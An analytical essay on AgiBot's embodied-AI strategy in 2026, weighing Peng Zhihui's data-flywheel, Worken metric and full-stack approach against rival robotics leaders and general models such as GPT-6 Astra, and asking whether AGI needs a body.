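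EI-Brain divided the robot's software by level of command, from the cloud down to the motors, whereas the newer scheme divides it by kind of activity. Motion intelligence covers much of what the cerebellum did. Interaction and task intelligence share the brain's former work, and task intelligence also extends down to arm movements. The newer scheme still has layers, as GO-2's slow and fast modules show, and Peng was still using the words "brain" and "cerebellum" in March.

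The new division among interaction, task and motion models creates a coordination problem. In a hypothetical example from 36氪, a robot is fetching an item from a shelf when somebody walks into its path and a worker changes the order. The interaction model has to process the new order, the task model has to discard its plan, and the motion model has to steer the robot around the person. AgiBot responded in October with AHA3, a hardware platform that runs all three models on one controller, with half the volume and about half the delay of the old one. The shorter delay helps, but the models' actions still have to be coordinated.

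Xiong Yan, who runs AgiBot's interaction business, explains in 智东西's *专访智元熊彦* (2026) why the team trained its interaction model, WITA-OMNI, on speech, images and movement together from the start. When they had added new kinds of input to an existing model, it lost some of its old abilities and the new information fitted poorly. This is arguably also a reason to doubt that separate models for conversation and physical work are the final design.

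### Does the data flywheel turn?

Peng's case for building so many robots rests on the data flywheel. In March he said the flywheel could "spin completely" at 10,000 robots. In April he predicted "exponential network effects" and said AgiBot expected it to start accelerating in 2026.

AgiBot's production has been impressive, but it has not grown exponentially. The company had built 5,000 robots by the end of 2025, 10,000 by 30 March 2026 and 15,000 by 28 June (Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026)), and it reached 20,000 in September, a rate of about 5,000 a quarter. This doesn't refute Peng, because the models could have improved faster than production grew, but the robot counts alone are not evidence of acceleration.

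Many of these robots also do work that would teach a factory or household robot little. In March Wang listed research, data collection and entertainment among the main uses, and described these uses as closer to development than to deployment. AgiBot delivered its 20,000th robot to Chimelong Spaceship Park, where, according to its company page, more than 300 of its machines are used in entertainment, education and visitor services. After the October launch, Peng told reporters that building 10,000 robots is a victory for manufacturing, while having 10,000 at work would be one for physical AI.

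In April Yao Maoqing estimated that the world had only about 500,000 hours of high-quality embodied data. By comparison, he said, one person would need ten billion hours to speak the text used to train GPT-5. The comparison is loose, since an hour of video from several cameras contains far more data than an hour of speech.

If half of AgiBot's 20,000 robots each recorded eight useful hours a day, they would produce 80,000 hours a day. That would match Yao's worldwide total in under a week and reach the 100 million hours he mentioned in July in about three and a half years. AgiBot's leaders still call data a bottleneck, which would be odd if it were accumulating at anything like that rate. Most robot hours must be going unrecorded or adding little that is new.

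Repetition is probably a large part of the reason. During the six-day broadcast from Longcheer, AgiBot's robots carried out 64,828 operations, according to 雷锋网's *具身下半场怎么打？智元用一场发布会，给出了自己的答案* (2026). At the reported success rate of 99.99%, about six failed, and those six may have been more instructive than the rest. OpenDriveLab's team found ordinary demonstrations so repetitive that they had a second person move objects, change the lighting or switch the instruction halfway through, which are the kinds of disruption a factory manager tries to prevent.

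The flywheel works better on a smaller scale. The convenience store is one example. In another, reported by 雷锋网, 100 robots practised together on failed cases and raised their success rate from around 50% to 98%. Robots can clearly get better at the jobs they already do. Peng makes the larger claim that this experience will make them good at other jobs, which AgiBot's deployment figures do not yet test.

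### Worken and the cost of a rare failure

On 29 October Peng proposed a measure of robots' work called Worken, or effective intelligent working hours:

Worken = active robots × autonomous working hours × relative output

Robots that are broken, offline or under maintenance don't count as active, and hours under remote control don't count as autonomous. Relative output is 1.0 when a robot produces as much acceptable work per hour as a standard worker. If nine robots each work autonomously for 20 hours at a relative output of 0.9, they produce 162 Worken. Peng wants customers to pay per Worken, as they pay for language models per token.

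This is a much better measure than the number of robots built, and a demonstration with a hidden operator doesn't count toward it. It suits factories best, because the standard output of a dancer or a guide is hard to define. It also doesn't count the people who keep the robots running. Wang said in October that AgiBot had gone from one maintenance worker per robot to one for every ten, and was aiming for one for every thirty.

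Those ratios depend on very high reliability. In March Peng said that G2 robots at the manufacturer Joyson took a little over 12 seconds for a difficult assembly step and succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Wang said that production lines often require a success rate of 99.9% or 99.99%. A robot that repeats a 12-second cycle 24 hours a day completes 7,200 cycles daily, so at 99.9% it fails about seven times. A technician who looks after ten such robots would face 72 failures a day, or one every 20 minutes. At 99.99%, failures would be more than three hours apart.

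GO-3 Preview's 73.2% success rate on tasks it had not trained for would mean more than 1,900 failures a day at the same pace. That is why Wang described large-scale pre-training as only the first step, before further training on data from the particular workstation. The general model may shorten that further training, but factories still need it.

### What Peng says about risk

Peng's warnings in the March interview were about injury and product quality. He said the owner of a faulty phone can restart it, but a small fault in a robot can grow with use until the robot injures someone or damages its surroundings, sometimes irreversibly. He raised this to explain why it is hard to build 10,000 robots to the same standard. His remedies were closer work with suppliers, better components, and a pilot factory to check each process before mass production.

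That approach works better for a joint that overheats than for a model that misjudges a scene. AgiBot also wants its robots to keep learning after delivery, so a robot's software may have changed six months after it passed a factory test. A world model could make such robots safer if it predicts collisions accurately and early enough to avoid them.

In that interview, Peng did not discuss alignment (whether a model's aims match what its makers intended) or the possibility that people might lose control of very capable systems. The interviewer asked about production, technology and the market, and raised neither subject.

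## Peng's view beside those of other leaders in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, on 3 September 2026. The following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The fifth version was very good, according to Williams (2026) in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Astra chose the arm's movements, and ordinary software calculated the joint angles. Most robot companies had assumed this would require a model trained specially on robot data.

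Wang Xingxing (王兴兴) reacted more openly than most. He founded AgiBot's main rival, Unitree (宇树), a Hangzhou company known for robot dogs and dancing humanoids. *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that on 20 August Wang expected robots' "ChatGPT moment" in two to three years at the fastest and five or even ten at the slowest. In a speech on 12 October, after his engineers had tried GPT-6 on Unitree's robots, he said the moment might be only a year or two away, and that GPT-7 could crack embodied intelligence next year (胡, 2026, *GPT-7可能将具身智能问题打穿”，机器人爆发会提前到来吗？*). He also said that his biggest mistake of the past decade or so was "not believing in AI enough" (China Daily, 2026, *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs*).

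Wang's test for that moment is whether a robot can follow spoken or written instructions to complete about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings. A robot could pass by succeeding in 64% of all combinations of task and setting (0.8 × 0.8). That would be a huge advance on today's robots but still far below the 99.99% that some production lines require.

### How well Astra controls a robot

Astra is much better at reaching for things than at fitting them together. 虎嗅's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

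Xu Huazhe, a robotics founder who teaches at Tsinghua University, found much the same. At a conference in Shanghai, he described his team's tests (母, 2026, *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子*). Earlier vision-language models could bring a robot's hand near an object but then made useless movements. Astra could pick up a chopstick, turn it and hand it over, but it couldn't use chopsticks to push things about, stack boxes or fold clothes. Xu concluded that general models can now partly work out what objects are present and how to grasp them, but don't really understand how objects respond to force.

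Nvidia's researchers tested Astra in mid-October without giving it any extra training on robot data. It succeeded in 66.3% of pick-and-place attempts, a higher rate than π0.5, a specialised model from the American company Physical Intelligence. But Astra took 18.56 seconds to work out an action, while π0.5 took tens of milliseconds (定焦One's *具身智能，变天了* (2026)). In April 新智元 reported that AgiBot's robots at Longcheer took 18 to 20 seconds per operation, so Astra would need about as long to work out one action as those robots took to complete a whole operation.

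Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, wrote that switching his lab's robot software to Astra had pushed all its benchmarks to about 99% overnight (徐 (2026), in *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天*). That is much higher than the 66.3% for direct control, probably because Fan's software gives the model a framework to work in. But robots that do well on benchmarks can still fail at folding clothes.

These results are more consistent with Peng's October statement that general models lack experience of gravity and friction than with his claim that large models had solved "understanding the world". He made that claim in April and again in his MWC speech two months later, so he had not simply misspoken.

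### Should one company build both body and model?

When reporters asked about Unitree at AgiBot's partner conference on 17 April 2026, Peng said that Unitree concentrates on robot bodies, while AgiBot covers the full stack, from bodies and models to customers' workplaces. He said AgiBot aimed to put its platform to work and raise customers' productivity rather than sell a general hardware platform (定焦One's *智元,想跟宇樹爭第一* (2026)).

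The contrast is real but slightly exaggerated. In August 2025 Wang said that most of Unitree's AI team works on getting robots to do useful tasks, and that the company publicises this less because progress hasn't been perfect (Geopolitechs' *Current Robot‘s Embodied AI Remain Inadequate*). An investor told 定焦One that the two companies' general models were not far apart, and that the industry had no agreed way to measure them. Both companies took in a little over a billion yuan in 2025. Unitree made a net profit of more than 600 million yuan, so the full stack had not yet proved the better business, though Unitree had years of robot-dog sales behind it.

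Brett Adcock, who runs the Californian humanoid maker Figure, agrees with Peng about building both the robot and its AI. When he ended Figure's partnership with OpenAI in February 2025, he told TechCrunch that a robot company can't outsource its AI for the same reason it can't outsource its hardware. If a robot's hand keeps dropping cups, a company that controls both can change the fingers or the model.

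Karol Hausman, the chief executive of Physical Intelligence, has taken the opposite approach. He told The New York Times in November 2024 that his company was building one generalist brain to control any robot. Peak XV's *Physical Intelligence*, an undated summary of a talk by Hausman and a colleague, gives the reasoning: intelligence is the bottleneck, not hardware, and one model trained across all robots and tasks will outperform any specialist. The wording is that of Peak XV, an investment firm. A company with a single humanoid can't easily pool experience across different robots.

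Wang agreed in August 2025 that intelligence was the bottleneck, and said that hardware, including dexterous hands, was already sufficient. Cang Yu of Galbot, a Beijing robot company, said almost the reverse in July 2026: "the brain is ready; it is the hands that are holding things back" (Gasgoo's *Galbot's Cang Yu* (2026)). Astra's trouble with the puzzle piece doesn't show who is right. A person would fit the piece easily, but a person has both much better hands than a $150 robot arm and a better understanding of how to use them.

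All these leaders recommend the business they are in. Robot bodies become more valuable if OpenAI supplies the brains, and shares in Unitree, which makes robots, rose by more than 70% in the last two weeks of October. Hausman needs other people's robots to become interchangeable. Peng has hedged more than the others, since he argued in October that good bodies would be worth building whether or not general models master physical skills.

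The software companies may end up closer to Peng's arrangement than to Hausman's. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI will build a humanoid and show a demonstration in 2027, according to 虎嗅's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026). Wang Qian, who runs the robot company X Square (自变量), pointed out in September that a general-model company entering robotics would still have to collect physical data, build simulators and tests, and deal with hardware, which he said would make it just another embodied-intelligence company. His point is fair, though such a company would have far more money and computing power than X Square.

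### One model or several layers?

Helix, the model that Adcock's Figure introduced in February 2025, divides the work between a vision-language model that interprets the scene seven to nine times a second and a smaller model that controls the upper body 200 times a second. In January 2026 Figure added a third layer for balance and contact, which runs about 1,000 times a second. This design is close to the split between brain and cerebellum in AgiBot's EI-Brain, but Figure uses trained models in place of most of the hand-built control software.

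Hausman's single model also has layers, though they are harder to see. π0.5, which Physical Intelligence published in April 2025, first outputs the next small task as text and then generates the movements for it. The same model does both, so engineers can train the two steps together. AgiBot's GO-2 does something similar.

Wang said in 2025 that end-to-end models would be critical over the following two to five years. But in October 2026 he said that software for movement can run on the robot, while decisions and large deployments still depend on the cloud. His main reason for splitting the computing, in 2025, was the battery, which limits a robot's computers to about 100 watts at peak.

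Speed makes layers hard to avoid for now. At 50 commands a second, each command must be ready within 0.02 seconds, and Astra's 18.56 seconds is more than 900 times too long. When someone had Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walking at that rate, the robot kept going for only five seconds. 虎嗅 reports that most people at IROS 2026, a large robotics conference, expected general and specialised models to share the work.

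Han Zheng, who runs the robot company 苏度, described that split in September, with the general model understanding and planning while lower-level models grasp, move and insert. He added that the lower-level skills have to work almost every time, including in new settings, or even the best plan will fail. AgiBot already works roughly this way. Better general models would therefore first improve the planner at the top of Peng's system, which is also the part AgiBot could most easily buy from another company.

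### Real robots, simulation or video?

Wang has objected to the industry's focus on robot data since the World Robot Conference in August 2025, where he called VLA models "relatively dumb" and said, "People are paying too much attention to foundational data" (KrASIA's *Unitree’s founder disputes VLA consensus, backs video-trained models for robotics*). He thought the problem was the models themselves, and that a well-designed one might need only a little good data.

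Wang preferred models that generate video. Such a model first produces footage of a robot tidying a room, for example, and the robot then uses the footage to guide its movements. The approach is attractive because the internet is full of video. Generating video takes a lot of computing power, although Wang said the pictures only need to be good enough to guide the robot.

Lang Xianpeng, who heads autonomous driving at the carmaker Li Auto, replied on 10 December 2025 that large-scale real-world data matters more than the model's architecture (Pandaily's *Li Auto SVP Responds to Unitree Founder’s Criticism of VLA Model* (2025)). His view is much closer to Peng's. It also suits Li Auto, which has a fleet of cars on the road.

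Wang's sharpest challenge to Peng came in March 2026, at Nvidia's GTC conference. 新浪网's *王兴兴GTC最新演讲* (2026) reports him saying that even 10,000 robots, with 10,000 people sent to collect data, might not produce good results, because data quality is uneven and hardware and sensors differ. Less than two weeks later, Peng claimed that 10,000 robots were enough for the data flywheel.

AgiBot's own figures partly support Wang's point. Of those 10,000 robots, 5,008 belonged to the Lingxi line and 2,126 to the Expedition line. Only 2,909 were Genies, the line that AgiBot showed at work in the Longcheer factory. If factory skills have to come mainly from robots that do factory work, less than a third of the 10,000 were relevant.

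Wang has since moved some way towards Peng's view. In October he said that data from real robots is still crucial for the last few centimetres of a movement and for raising success rates, and that Unitree focuses particularly on this data because the company makes robot bodies. This division is sensible because video can show a robot roughly where to put its hand, but not how hard to push there.

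Wang He (王鹤), the Peking University researcher who founded Galbot, has relied mainly on simulation. His team's *GraspVLA* (2025) trained a grasping model on a billion frames of simulated action. A simulator can repeat a task a million times without breaking anything, and can change the lighting and the table each time. Simulation works less well where the physics is hard to imitate, as with soft cloth or sticky lids, so success at grasping is only modest evidence that the approach would work for laundry.

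In April 2026, 定焦One sorted the Chinese companies by their main source of data: simulation for Galbot, real robots for Unitree, and a mixture for AgiBot. An investor told the outlet that none of them was far ahead of its peers at handling new situations. If one source were clearly best, the companies using it would probably have been ahead by then.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for more than a decade, wants machines to learn world models largely from video. V-JEPA 2, a model he and his colleagues published in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. After this training, it could plan pick-and-place movements for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is good evidence for Wang's view that video can replace much of the robot data, at least for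 simple movements.

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba robot vacuum, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay, that the usual data, videos of people's hands, leave out the most important part, which is what the hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure. In an experiment he describes, a person took about four times as long to light a match with numbed fingertips, despite seeing just as well as before.

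Brooks's argument fits Astra's failures with puzzle pieces and folding. It fits AgiBot's assembly lines less well, because robots there succeed almost every time at one repeated job without anything like human touch. But Brooks is writing about general dexterity, and a robot can practise one job until what it can't feel hardly matters.

Brooks also advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking humanoid because of the energy released if it falls. Wang, who sells such robots, recommended two to three metres in March 2026, but either distance is hard to keep in a kitchen.

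| | Body and model together? | One model or layers? | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng Zhihui | Both, plus deployment (April 2026) | Motion, interaction and task intelligence (March 2026) | Robots at work (March 2026) |
| Wang Xingxing | Makes bodies and tests GPT-6 on them (October 2026) | End-to-end models (August 2025) | Video and simulation first (March 2026), real robots for precision (October 2026) |
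| Wang He | – | – | Simulation (*GraspVLA*, 2025) |
| Karol Hausman | One brain for any robot (November 2024) | One model (November 2024) | – |
| Brett Adcock | Both (February 2025) | – | – |
| Yann LeCun | – | Separate modules around a world model (2022 paper) | Video, then a little robot data (June 2025) |
| Rodney Brooks | – | – | Touch, which current data lack (September 2025) |

### Can AGI do without a body?

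Of these leaders, Brooks has come closest to saying that a mind needs a body. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world, which meant connecting the system to it through sensors and actuators. Wang He applies the claim to learning in his line about physical interaction as a bottleneck, which the CSET study quotes.

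LeCun takes a middle position. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that the reality could be simulated. To support this, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes of visual data, based on about 16,000 waking hours and optic nerves that carry roughly 20 megabytes a second. That is about fifty times the text used to train a large language model, which he put at around 2 × 10^13 bytes.

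The comparison shows how much text leaves out, but not that a mind needs the rest, because children born blind receive almost none of those bytes and grow up just as intelligent. They still have hands and ears, so they aren't evidence that a mind can develop without a body.

The best evidence for that comes from the laboratories that pursue AGI mainly through software. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation by its AI of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting each of *n* variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every choice takes up to 2^*n* attempts, and the hypothesis was that any method needs time exponential in *n*. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came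 with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

An obvious reply is that proofs are unusually easy to check. A computer can verify each step within moments, so a model can fail many times with little waste. A robot that folds a shirt badly has to unfold it before trying again, which is slow, and someone has to decide what counts as well folded.

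This reply is right about housework. It gives a good reason not to expect robots to improve as fast as AI mathematicians, and it supports Peng's view that physical data are hard to get. But it doesn't support the claim that abstract thought needs a body, because it only explains why physical skill is slow to learn. Someone who still holds that claim has to argue that refuting the hypothesis was a narrow achievement, as chess was. That was easier to argue about a chess program than about general models that also write software and, in Astra's case, paint bridges with a robot arm.

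The claim about learning holds up better, though in a weaker form. 定焦One cites a report by the bank Nomura that OpenAI has bought about 10 million hours of embodied data, twenty times what Yao Maoqing thought existed worldwide in April. The two figures may not be comparable, since Yao meant only high-quality data. If OpenAI is paying for that much, it presumably doubts that text and ordinary video are enough for physical work. But it can buy the data without giving its model a body, as Peng's own explanation of general models' progress would suggest.

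Jin Ge, who runs the robot company 灵御智能, goes further, telling 定焦One that physical data also improve a language model's non-physical abilities. That would support the claim about learning. Researchers could test Jin's claim by training two otherwise identical models, one without the physical data, and comparing how well they reason. Even if Jin is right, the refutation suggests that physical data help some kinds of thinking more than others.

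The claim about work still holds, and Peng's argument depends only on that claim. An AI without a body can plan a meal, order the ingredients and explain the recipe, but it can't chop the onions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", without specifying how much of that work has to be physical. The company's plan for a humanoid suggests that it wants its systems to do physical work as well.
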